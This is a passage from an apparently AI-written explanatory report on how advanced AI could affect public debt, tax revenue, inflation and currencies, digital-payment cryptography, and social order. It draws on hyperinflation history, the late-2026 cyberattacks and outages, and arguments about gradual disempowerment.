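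The type of AI may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren compared open models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. None of the explanations above obviously predicts this difference.

These movements are tiny for a government's budget. If interest rates fall by 0.1 percentage points, a government with debt of 120% of GDP saves 0.12% of GDP a year, but only once it has refinanced all of that debt. The study also measures how investors updated their beliefs during three years in which AI had little effect on total output. It doesn't show how rates would move once growth had visibly accelerated.

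Other forces could push rates up whatever savers believe about AI. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, estimates that the natural real rate in rich countries, the rate that balances saving and investment, fell by about 5 points over half a century. Market rates have risen sharply in recent years, so that decline may be over. Silicon Continent's *r without g* attributes the long fall to demand for assets growing faster than supply. Between 1950 and 2024, ageing, inequality and slower growth raised Americans' demand for assets by 415% of GDP, while supply grew by only 31% of GDP. If AI companies and governments now issue a great deal of new debt, supply could start to catch up, and these borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract buyers.

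### What happens to tax revenue if AI replaces workers

The primary deficit may affect government debt more than interest rates do. Income and payroll taxes bring in about 85% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. If AI takes over people's work, the government could lose revenue just as more people need its help.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could ever raise from taxes on labour. Very high tax rates discourage work, so there is a limit:

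maximum labour-tax revenue as a share of output = L / (1 + e × L)

L is labour's share of income, and e measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. If e is 0.5 and workers receive two-thirds of income, taxes on labour can raise at most 50% of output. That limit drops to 18% if labour's share falls to 20%, and to just under 10% if the share falls to 10%. All levels of American government together collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. By this formula, taxes on labour could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%.

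Revenue wouldn't necessarily fall in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood note that AI could raise output so much that workers earn more in total, even with a smaller share of output. Whether the government can then pay its bills depends on how fast its spending grows. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and interest, at 17.5%.

| | Output | Labour income | Revenue | Spending | Primary balance |
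|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 100 | 60 | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| **AI boom, spending stays the same** | 150 | 45 | 32 | 27 | +5 |
| **AI boom, spending keeps pace with output** | 150 | 45 | 32 | 40.5 | −8.5 |
| **No boom, but AI replaces workers** | 100 | 30 | 21 | 32 | −11 |

The last row adds benefits worth 5% of output for people who have lost their jobs. This is the most dangerous case because the government needs to borrow 11% of output each year while the economy isn't growing.

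In the boom, the government could solve its problem by taxing capital more, but it might struggle to do so. Barhoumi and colleagues expect higher corporate taxes to replace only part of the lost revenue, since companies can move profits abroad and countries compete to attract them. Taxing capital can also reduce investment. If an investor needs a return of at least 8% a year to build a data centre, a tax that cuts the return from 8% to 6% stops the project. But if the data centre earns 20% because it has few competitors, the government can tax most of the extra 12 points, which economists call a rent, and the investor will still build it. In practice rents are hard to identify, because a high return may only compensate the investor for the risk that the project would fail.

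Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxes on consumption while people still do most of the consuming. Replacing all US taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5% or a flat personal income tax of about 31%. A consumption tax falls on people who live off their shares as well as people who live off wages, and it reduces what existing savings can buy. If the government introduced such a tax without warning and without cutting other taxes, $200,000 of savings would buy only what $145,000 buys today.

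Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. A consumption tax would not cover these uses. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could then tax the AI systems' capital, at about 4% a year in their simplest model. The same tax would do more harm if introduced earlier, because it would mainly discourage investment.

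Governments have changed their tax systems on this scale before, but rarely quickly. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) cites the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value-added tax in the second half. Governments adopted these taxes in response to major changes in the economy, sometimes late. If AI replaced workers within five years and a government took ten to change its taxes, it would have to borrow heavily in the meantime.

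### The case that AI will shrink the debt

AI could instead rescue governments from debts they already have. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, makes the clearest version of this argument for the United States. It starts from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, in which federal debt rises from about 100% of GDP today to 172% in 2055. If productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, the debt would level off near 124%.

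Part of this gain comes from the economy being about 16% larger after thirty years of an extra half-point of growth, which alone would lower the debt ratio from 172% of GDP to about 148%. The rest has to come from smaller deficits. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending grows more slowly because the cost of health care for the elderly depends mainly on how many elderly people there are. State pensions also rise with wages only until a person retires, and then with prices.

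Kung and Paron assume that real interest rates eventually rise by as much as growth does, so the gap between the two in the debt equation stays the same. Even then, an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth is worth $1.3 trillion to holders of US debt, and an extra half-point is worth $6.5 trillion. These totals are rough because the post puts the revenue increase from a 1% rise in GDP at 1.07% in one place and 1.53% in another.

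A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes tax revenue will respond to growth as it did in the past, when faster growth raised wages. If growth from AI went mainly to company profits, revenue might grow more slowly than the economy, as in the table above, and much of the gain would disappear. Congress could also give away the extra revenue. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 helped to eliminate the surpluses that the US government ran in the late 1990s.

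Modest AI progress wouldn't be enough to fix the budget. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that generative AI would reduce US federal deficits by about $400 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office was then projecting deficits of over $20 trillion for the same period. So the optimistic case depends on AI adding a lot to growth while most people stay in paid work, or on the government learning to tax capital in time.

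### Countries that only buy AI

A country that buys AI services from abroad could face higher interest rates without much extra growth. Capital moves between countries, so if American rates rose by 3 points, other governments would have to offer more to keep their lenders. If a country with debt of 60% of GDP paid 3 points more on all of it, while AI added only half a point to its growth, its debt-to-GDP ratio would rise by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year.

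A country that buys its AI from abroad is also at greater risk of losing tax revenue. Imagine a company that pays its call-centre staff $10 million a year, on which the government collects $2.5 million in tax. The company replaces them with a $4 million subscription to a foreign AI service and makes $6 million more in profit. If the government taxes profits at 20%, it now collects $1.2 million, less than half as much. The AI company's profits are mostly taxable in another country. If the call centre instead served foreign customers who cancelled their contracts and bought the AI service directly, the country would lose the whole $10 million, along with the foreign currency the call centre brought in.

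Drawing on an IMF scenario exercise, Barhoumi and colleagues expect tax revenue to come under the most pressure in countries that mainly consume AI services. They also warn that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would take away the exports that many poorer countries rely on to grow. Some of those governments have debts in dollars, which they can't print, so they have to earn or borrow dollars to repay them.

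Buying AI is still better than going without it. The call centre's owners have $6 million more to spend or invest, and cheap AI could improve schools and clinics that can't find enough staff. But a government can use those gains to pay its debts only if it can tax them.

### How governments avoid paying in full

A government that can't carry its debt has several ways to pay its lenders less than it promised, and each hurts different people.

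| | What the government does | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed payments** | Stops paying interest or repaying bonds on time | Holders of those bonds, including banks and pension funds |
| **Restructuring** | Replaces its bonds with new ones that pay less or later | Holders of the replaced bonds |
| **Inflation** | Pays in full, in money that buys less | Anyone with deposits, bonds or pensions fixed in that currency |
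| **Forced low-rate lending** | Makes banks and pension funds lend to it at rates below inflation | Depositors and pension savers |

A government is in sovereign default when it misses payments or restructures its debt, and one often leads to the other. Argentina defaulted in 2001 and offered its lenders new bonds in 2005. Greece restructured its debt in 2012, and private lenders had to give up more than half the face value of their bonds.

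Greece's restructuring also cost people who had never bought Greek bonds. Banks in Cyprus held a lot of them and took heavy losses. In March 2013 Cyprus closed its banks for almost two weeks. Deposits of up to €100,000 were safe, but people with more than that in the Bank of Cyprus lost nearly half of the amount above the limit.

A government that borrows in its own currency never has to default for lack of money, because its central bank can create more. The United States could still miss a payment if Congress refused to raise the legal limit on borrowing. Otherwise, such governments are more likely to choose inflation or force institutions to lend to them at low rates, neither of which breaks the terms of a bond. Inflation doesn't help with debt in foreign currencies or with bonds whose payments rise with prices.

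Forced low-rate lending works slowly and is easy to overlook. If a bank pays 2% on deposits while prices rise by 5% a year, savings lose a quarter of their purchasing power in ten years. After the Second World War, the US central bank held down interest rates on government bonds until 1951, and banking rules kept deposit rates low for decades afterwards. Along with strong growth and bursts of inflation, these low rates helped reduce federal debt from 106% of GDP in 1946 to about a quarter of GDP by the mid-1970s. Savers lost money, but the government did not default and public services kept running.

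Default doesn't remove the primary deficit. A government that stops paying interest still has to pay its nurses and police officers, and it may be unable to borrow for a time. If its primary deficit is 2% of GDP, it has to close that gap with tax rises or spending cuts, which is painful but possible. If AI has cut its tax revenue and its primary deficit is 11% of GDP, it would have to cut about a third of its spending at once. In Europe, cuts half that size have coincided with far more riots and strikes. A government in that position would probably turn to its central bank for money before making such large cuts.

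## Could rapid AI progress destroy a currency?

Rapid AI progress could destroy a currency if a government lost much of its tax revenue, paid its bills with newly created money, and had too little growth to absorb that money. Countries that buy AI from abroad and already have weak currencies are most at risk. A government that manages to tax an AI boom does not need to create money this way. AI could also break the cryptography that protects digital payments, which is a bigger threat to Bitcoin than to dollars or euros.

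### What gives money its value

A $20 note costs a few cents to print, and the US government won't exchange it for gold. People accept it because they have good reason to expect that others will accept it later. Anyone who owes US tax needs dollars to pay it. The central bank limits the amount of money and can sell bonds it owns to take money out of circulation. Shops also have goods to sell, and money would be useless without them.

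A currency can outlive its government's support. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government printed large amounts of new, badly made banknotes, and in 1993 it cancelled the old ones. People in the Kurdish north, which the government did not control, kept using the old notes, partly because nobody could print more of them. When the occupation authorities replaced both kinds in 2003–04, they gave 150 replacement dinars for each old dinar, but only one for each of Saddam's.

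A textbook equation connects trust, supply and goods:

price level = money × speed of spending / output

The speed of spending is how often an average dollar changes hands in a year. It rises when people lose trust in money and hurry to spend it. If AI raises output by 20% and nothing else changes, prices fall by 17%. If the government also creates 50% more money, prices rise by 25% instead. If the speed of spending then doubles, prices reach 2.5 times their original level.

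### Cheaper goods and missing taxes

Overall, AI could either raise or lower prices. Barhoumi and colleagues expect it to expand what the economy can produce, while job losses reduce what households buy. Both would push prices down, but companies would also invest more, which would push prices up. Central banks might also find inflation harder to predict, because unemployment would no longer show how close the economy was to its limits.

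Falling prices hurt borrowers, who owe the same amount while their incomes shrink. They don't destroy a currency, though, since each unit buys more. A central bank can also create money to stop the fall.

The danger comes from lost tax revenue. In the worst case in the previous section, AI replaces workers without a boom, and the government has a primary deficit of 11% of output each year. Suppose nobody will lend to it and the central bank creates the money. If people hold central bank money worth 20% of yearly output, the bank has to increase the supply of that money by 55% in the first year. If distrust has reduced their holdings to 5% of output, the bank has to more than triple the supply. Once holdings fall to about 1.8%, the bank has to increase the supply by half to cover each month's deficit, and prices rise at the pace of hyperinflation.

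Growth would cover only part of a deficit of that size. If output grew by 10% a year and people still held money worth a fifth of output, the central bank could safely create new money worth about 2% of output each year.

### How fiscal dominance develops

Fiscal dominance usually begins long before anyone talks about printing money:

1. Investors doubt that the government can repay its debt and demand higher interest rates.
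2. The central bank buys government bonds with new money to keep those rates down.
3. The government spends the money, and prices rise because there are no more goods than before.
4. The central bank would normally raise interest rates, but that would add to the government's interest bill, so the bank holds back.
5. People see that nobody will stop the inflation, and they exchange their money for goods or foreign currency.
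6. Taxes lose value before they arrive. If prices rise by 50% a month, a tax paid two months late is worth only 44% of what the government was owed. The deficit grows, and the central bank has to create even more money.

A strict central bank may not be able to prevent this. In *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, Sargent and Wallace (1981) showed that if the government keeps running deficits and interest rates exceed economic growth, a central bank that refuses to create money now will have to create more later, because the debt grows until investors won't hold any more of it.

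But the process often stops early. Japan's government debt passed 200% of GDP and its central bank bought about half of the government's bonds, yet inflation stayed near zero for most of two decades. Most of the lenders were Japanese and were willing to hold yen. While the US central bank was holding interest rates down after the Second World War, inflation reached nearly 20% in the year to March 1947 and then fell.

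Money can also lose most of its value without hyperinflation. Inflation of 25% a year triples prices in five years, which this report counts as an economic collapse. Turkish consumer prices rose about sixfold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, mainly because the central bank cut interest rates when inflation was already high. Savers suffered badly, but the state kept working and people still used the lira.

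### The record of hyperinflation

The usual threshold of 50% a month, which goes back to the economist Phillip Cagan, works out at about 12,900% a year. Hanke and Krus (2012), in *World Hyperinflations*, found 56 episodes that met it, the earliest in revolutionary France in the 1790s. These are four of the worst:

| | Price rise in the worst month | Time for prices to double | What replaced the money |
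|---|---|---|---|
| **Hungary, July 1946** | 42 quadrillion % | 15 hours | The forint, in August 1946 |
| **Zimbabwe, November 2008** | 80 billion % | 25 hours | Foreign currencies, in early 2009 |
| **Yugoslavia, January 1994** | 313 million % | 34 hours | A new dinar tied to the German mark, that month |
| **Germany, October 1923** | 29,500% | 3.7 days | The rentenmark, in November 1923 |

### Germany in 1923

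Germany had paid for the First World War largely by borrowing, and afterwards it owed reparations to the winners. After it fell behind on the reparations, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923. The German government paid workers there to strike, which raised its spending just as it lost coal and taxes. By October, taxes covered only about 1% of government spending. A dollar had cost 4.2 marks before the war, and in November 1923 it cost 4.2 trillion.

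People spent their wages within hours. Towns and companies issued emergency notes, some of them for a fixed amount of rye or gold. The 1923 harvest was good, but farmers didn't want to sell it for paper marks, so people in the cities went hungry while there was grain in the countryside.

Crowds looted food shops that autumn, and mobs attacked Jews in Berlin. A Communist uprising in Hamburg killed about 100 people, and Hitler tried to seize power in Munich. The government gave the army emergency powers, and the republic survived.

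On 15 November the government introduced a new currency, the rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks, and the central bank stopped lending to the state. The new currency worked within weeks. It was officially backed by a mortgage on German land and industry, but nobody could exchange notes for land. The strict limit on the number of notes probably mattered more.

Savers didn't get their wealth back. The government's war debt of 154 billion marks, much of which citizens had bought as patriotic savings, was worth about 15 pfennigs in the new money. Later laws restored a small part of some claims.

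### Zimbabwe in 2007–09

Zimbabwe's economy had been shrinking for years before hyperinflation began in 2007. From 2000 the government had seized most of the large commercial farms, and food production and exports fell. The central bank created money to pay for government spending. In 2007 the government ordered shops to cut their prices, often by half, and the shelves emptied. Official inflation figures stopped in July 2008. Researchers estimated later rates by comparing the price of the same company's shares in Harare and London.

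People turned to US dollars, South African rand and fuel coupons, often illegally. Families with relatives abroad could still buy food, while those who depended on a government salary could not. Public services broke down much further than in Germany. Teachers and nurses stopped going to work because the bus cost more than they earned. Harare's taps went dry when the water authority ran out of treatment chemicals, and a cholera epidemic infected nearly 100,000 people and killed over 4,000.

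In early 2009 Zimbabwe's government legalised foreign currencies and began paying its staff US$100 a month. Prices stabilised almost at once, goods came back to the shops, and many schools and hospitals reopened. In 2015 the central bank bought back the old money at 35 quadrillion Zimbabwe dollars to one US dollar. Robert Mugabe stayed in power until 2017.

Restoring a national currency has been much harder. The government brought back a Zimbabwe dollar in 2019, but it lost nearly all its value, and another currency replaced it in 2024.

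### How hyperinflations end

*The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent, 1982) covers Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany after the First World War. In each country prices stopped rising within weeks of a believable change in policy. The governments moved towards balanced budgets, and the central banks refused to lend to them without security. Germany, for example, decided to dismiss a quarter of its public employees.

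The amount of money kept growing afterwards. Austria had more than six times as many banknotes in circulation at the end of 1924 as in August 1922, yet prices barely changed. People trusted the currency again and were willing to hold more of it. Sargent thought a believable reform could end inflation with few job losses, but the economist Elmus Wicker later pointed out that unemployment rose sharply in Austria, Hungary and Poland.

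These reforms would be harder if AI had caused the deficit. Germany's tax revenue recovered when workers in the Ruhr returned to their jobs and inflation stopped eroding taxes before the government received them. If machines had permanently replaced a country's workers, a new currency wouldn't bring back the income tax those workers used to pay. The government would have to tax the owners of the machines or cut its spending to match what it could still collect.

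### Would an AI-rich economy look like this?

Most entries on Hanke and Krus's list come from wars and their aftermath, or from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. In these cases the state was failing or had lost much of its output, so there were fewer goods to buy as well as more money. An AI boom would instead raise output.

However, a few hyperinflations began without a war or the end of a state. Bolivia had one in 1984–85, after foreign banks stopped lending to it and the government kept spending. Tax revenue fell from nearly 10% of output to under 3%, partly because inflation reduced the real value of taxes before people paid them. Prices rose by over 180% in February 1985 alone. There were long strikes, but voters elected a new government that summer. It raised fuel prices, froze public pay, and stopped the inflation within weeks. More than 20,000 miners at the state mining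 company later lost their jobs.

Bolivia is a better guide than Germany to what AI could do to a country that buys AI but doesn't produce it, because such a country could, like Bolivia, lose tax revenue just as its debts became harder to refinance. The United States and China could tax their own AI companies, so they would be much less likely to face this.

Cheaper AI services also wouldn't protect everyone from inflation in necessities. If legal advice became almost free but imported wheat tripled in price because the currency had fallen, poor households would be worse off, even if the official price index barely moved.

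### Digital dollars and weak currencies

In Zimbabwe, people who wanted dollars had to find banknotes. Today they can buy stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one US dollar. The company backs the promise with reserves, mainly short-term US government debt. By late 2025 there were about $300 billion of stablecoins, and anyone with a phone and internet connection could hold them.

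Dollar tokens make it easier to escape a failing currency, which also makes the currency easier to bring down. If half the people in a country move their savings into dollar tokens, the government has to raise the same amount from a smaller stock of local money, so it creates that money faster and more people leave. Banks also lose deposits, and the central bank can't replace them with dollars it doesn't have. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that digital currencies linked to major ones could weaken central banks' influence, especially in smaller and more open economies.

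Nigeria's currency, the naira, lost about 70% of its dollar value between mid-2023 and early 2024. The authorities partly blamed trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and detained two of its executives. But the government had stopped propping up the naira in June 2023, and inflation was already high, so this trading was at most an additional cause.

People whose wages, pensions and deposits are all in a weak currency have the most to lose. Holders of dollar-pegged tokens take on other risks. USD Coin briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023 because part of its reserves was stuck in Silicon Valley Bank. TerraUSD, which relied on a trading scheme instead of reserves, lost nearly all its value in May 2022. Even a fully backed token can't protect its owner from US inflation.

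### The cryptography warning of December 2026

AI could also threaten digital money by breaking the mathematics that protects it. To send Bitcoin, the owner signs an instruction with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A better mathematical method could make that possible even if the software had no bugs.

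Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies didn't name the affected methods or publish the attacks, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

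The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and two other federal bodies had already announced on 2 December that discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch at once.

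Jones (2026), in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*, reports that Anthropic had raised concerns that week that the replacement methods, which are meant to protect against quantum computers, might be weaker than expected. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic says its papers on this subject are unrelated to the weaknesses it announced with OpenAI.

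### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin fell by almost 14% at one point on 3 December, to below $53,000, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that the price early on 5 December was about half its 4 November level. It was also about two-thirds below its October 2025 record of over $126,000.

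Fear about cryptography can't explain all of this. The reported prices imply that Bitcoin had already lost about a quarter of its value between 4 November and the start of 3 December. Lacsina's *Bitcoin plunges towards $40,000 as crypto borrowers face mounting pressure* notes that companies had borrowed against their digital assets, so some of the later selling may have been forced.

There is no public evidence that anyone can use the discoveries to find Bitcoin owners' private keys. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. This offers Bitcoin owners limited reassurance, because Bitcoin's signatures use a different method, based on elliptic curves.

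Bitcoin would also be slow to repair. It has no central bank or chief executive who can order an upgrade, which is partly why the bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast for Bitcoin's price to $100,000. Even after an upgrade, owners would probably have to move their coins to new addresses, which they couldn't do if they had lost their keys. A thief with a working attack could take those coins, and no bank would reverse the payment.

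### When payments fail but money keeps its value

A broken signature method would affect bank deposits differently from Bitcoin. A bank could freeze transfers, check customers' identities in person and correct false entries, and courts would still recognise the deposits. Customers might be unable to pay for anything in the meantime, but their dollars would keep their value. Bitcoin's price could fall to zero even if shops and card payments were working normally.

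Payment systems already fail without affecting the currency. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026) describes two failures of the European Central Bank's payment system in July, reportedly caused by a software update. Some payments were late, but nobody stopped accepting euros. People likewise kept accepting Irish pounds during the long bank closure of 1970.

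Few countries are ready for a longer failure. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) describes a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said a day-long outage at their country's largest payment provider would seriously threaten financial stability, and only 8% said people could widely make digital payments offline. Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. Jones adds that cash machines and deliveries might not cope with a sudden rush for cash, because both have declined as people use less of it.

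Banks have started to replace their cryptography, but the switch will take time. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that the toughest deadline for American banks comes from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Spies and criminals are already copying encrypted financial messages, which they could read later if they broke the encryption. On 2 December the Bank of England told lenders to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). A hurried switch is also risky, because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can.

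## Could social order break down while asset prices hold or rise?

Social order could break down while asset prices hold or rise, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and companies can make profits while many people lack water, police protection or a say in government. A cyberattack could cut off essential services within hours. Over years, AI could make governments and companies less dependent on ordinary people, and so less inclined to look after them. The computer failures of autumn 2026 had little to do with finance, though they were far milder than either of these scenarios.

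### The cyberattacks of October 2026

A wave of cyberattacks now known as "Black October" hit hundreds of companies and public bodies around the world in October 2026. The targets included the US Federal Election Commission, Sony, the tractor maker John Deere and the State Bank of India, according to Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*. Hackers also broke into freezers across Europe and at US military bases and raised the temperature until the food spoiled.

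On 12 October a criminal group called n0n named more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies as its victims and gave them a week to pay. The group had reached them through a single supplier of computer services, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026). By 23 October attackers were exploiting a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. In late October, North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

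There is no sign that one group was behind all the attacks. *Americans fear the worst after Pentagon doomsday prepping, 'Black October' cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that France blamed Iran for the freezer attacks. The attacks continued into November, when news emerged that hackers had broken into the US Air Force's main cloud computing system. On 27 November the British department that pays welfare benefits took many of its services offline, and officials would not rule out a cyberattack.

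### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email and other office services failed from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries.

A little over four hours after Microsoft's services came back, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs nationwide. Radar and radio signals had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The stop lasted four and three-quarter hours, until 8:15 that evening, and was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports about 12,500 cancelled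 flights, though the stop did not directly cause all of them.

JPMorgan Chase then had a technical failure on Monday 16 November, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. On Tuesday, Apple's App Store and music service went down after an internal update.

The same day, the network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages had problems. A defence official told the Associated Press that it was offline (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). But one source told Matishak (2026, *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*) that it was working on and off, and another said it had been unstable for weeks. By 20 November it seemed to be fixed.

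### What caused the outages

US officials said they had no evidence of a coordinated attack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the problems on organisations patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack.

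AI finds security flaws much faster than people can, and attackers can use it to find the same flaws, so engineers have to install many more patches with less time to test them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, which rises to 63% if it installs 1,000. If the bank waits to install them, attackers have longer to exploit the flaws.

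It is still unclear how many of the November outages had this cause. The claim that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress about AI-driven patches came from three anonymous sources. On 18 November, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated it misleading because it conflicted with official explanations. The NSA, for example, had mentioned only routine maintenance.

However, two named people have supported parts of the claim. Clayton linked the NSA's outage to work on PHP, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent bank glitches on AI-related security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

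The two largest outages have more ordinary explanations. Microsoft (2026) found a hidden Windows fault that made servers freeze under heavy load. The load built up because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

At the FAA, a new router in Arkansas sent thousands of connection attempts and overloaded older equipment. The contractor, L3Harris, said two types of router were incompatible, while the manufacturer said its device worked as the installer had configured it. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the contractor had installed the router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to the Associated Press's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

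So hurried patching probably caused some of the failures at the banks and the NSA, but there is no good evidence that it stopped the flights or the email.

### Share prices in the same weeks

Share prices mostly moved on other news. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had its worst day since March 2020 on 5 November, after midterm elections in which several opponents of data centres won. This was a week before the Microsoft outage. Yet by 11 November, after weeks of cyberattacks, the S&P 500 was slightly higher than at the end of October.

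The 6% to 9% fall in shares that followed is harder to separate from the outages, because Nvidia's chief executive resigned on the day Microsoft's services failed. But shares were still down on 20 November, a week after email and flights resumed.

These events caused disruption, but nothing close to civilisational collapse. The November outages lasted between a few hours and a few days, and governments kept working. Shops stayed open, though *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions some panic buying.

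### How a worse failure could spread

An attack on the power grid could do far more damage. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which advisers to the US government warned that a hospital could get its electricity back and still be unable to treat patients because it had no water. They also found that nobody understood well how long each service could run without the others. Responders might make things worse at first, since they often shut down healthy systems to protect them.

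Investors might not react much if they expected quick repairs. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The New York Stock Exchange opened the next morning on backup power, and share prices barely moved. A blackout of several months would probably cause a crash, but prices would fall only after the power failed, too late to serve as a warning.

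### Gradual disempowerment

Social order could also break down slowly, without any outage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies as AI takes over more tasks, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it.

The argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. Voters can remove a government and customers can leave a company, but companies also need workers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who will follow orders. No law requires this dependence, but it lets people force a change if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Refusing has much less effect once AI can do the work.

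Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from workers. A month-long general strike costs it nearly $7 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the total and workers pay $10 billion, the same strike costs less than $1 billion. The government may still care about its citizens, but they have lost most of their power to pressure it.

Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that keeps its human managers may lose customers to a cheaper rival that uses AI, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. According to Kulveit and colleagues, changes in the economy, the state and culture would also reinforce one another. For example, rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour them, while AI systems that write much of what people read could make those laws seem natural.

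Profits could grow as companies replace staff with cheaper AI, which benefits shareholders even if the former employees can no longer pay their rent. Asset prices could therefore rise throughout the process. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people eventually cannot get what they need to live.

That would not necessarily be a civilisational collapse in this report's sense, because a powerful state might be able to feed everyone and choose not to. The distinction would not help the people who went hungry, but it affects how to prepare, because stored food and a working local council would be poor protection against a government that no longer needed its people.

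History only partly supports the argument. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. But being useful has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Serfdom faded in England after the Black Death made labour scarce, but landlords in parts of eastern Europe later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants more tightly to the land.

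### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with large oil or mineral reserves to be badly governed. A ruler who can live off oil exports has less need for educated workers who pay taxes. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect on rich countries.

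They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace more senior people as AI improves. After that, schools would no longer pay for themselves. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $300,000 in tax because the child earns more. If AI removes 80% of that gain, the government gets back only $60,000. It would still have good non-financial reasons to educate children, but a data centre might look like a better investment.

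Drago and Laine think this can be avoided. They propose technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that fear of them doesn't justify handing AI to a few powerful people. They also want AI tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions.

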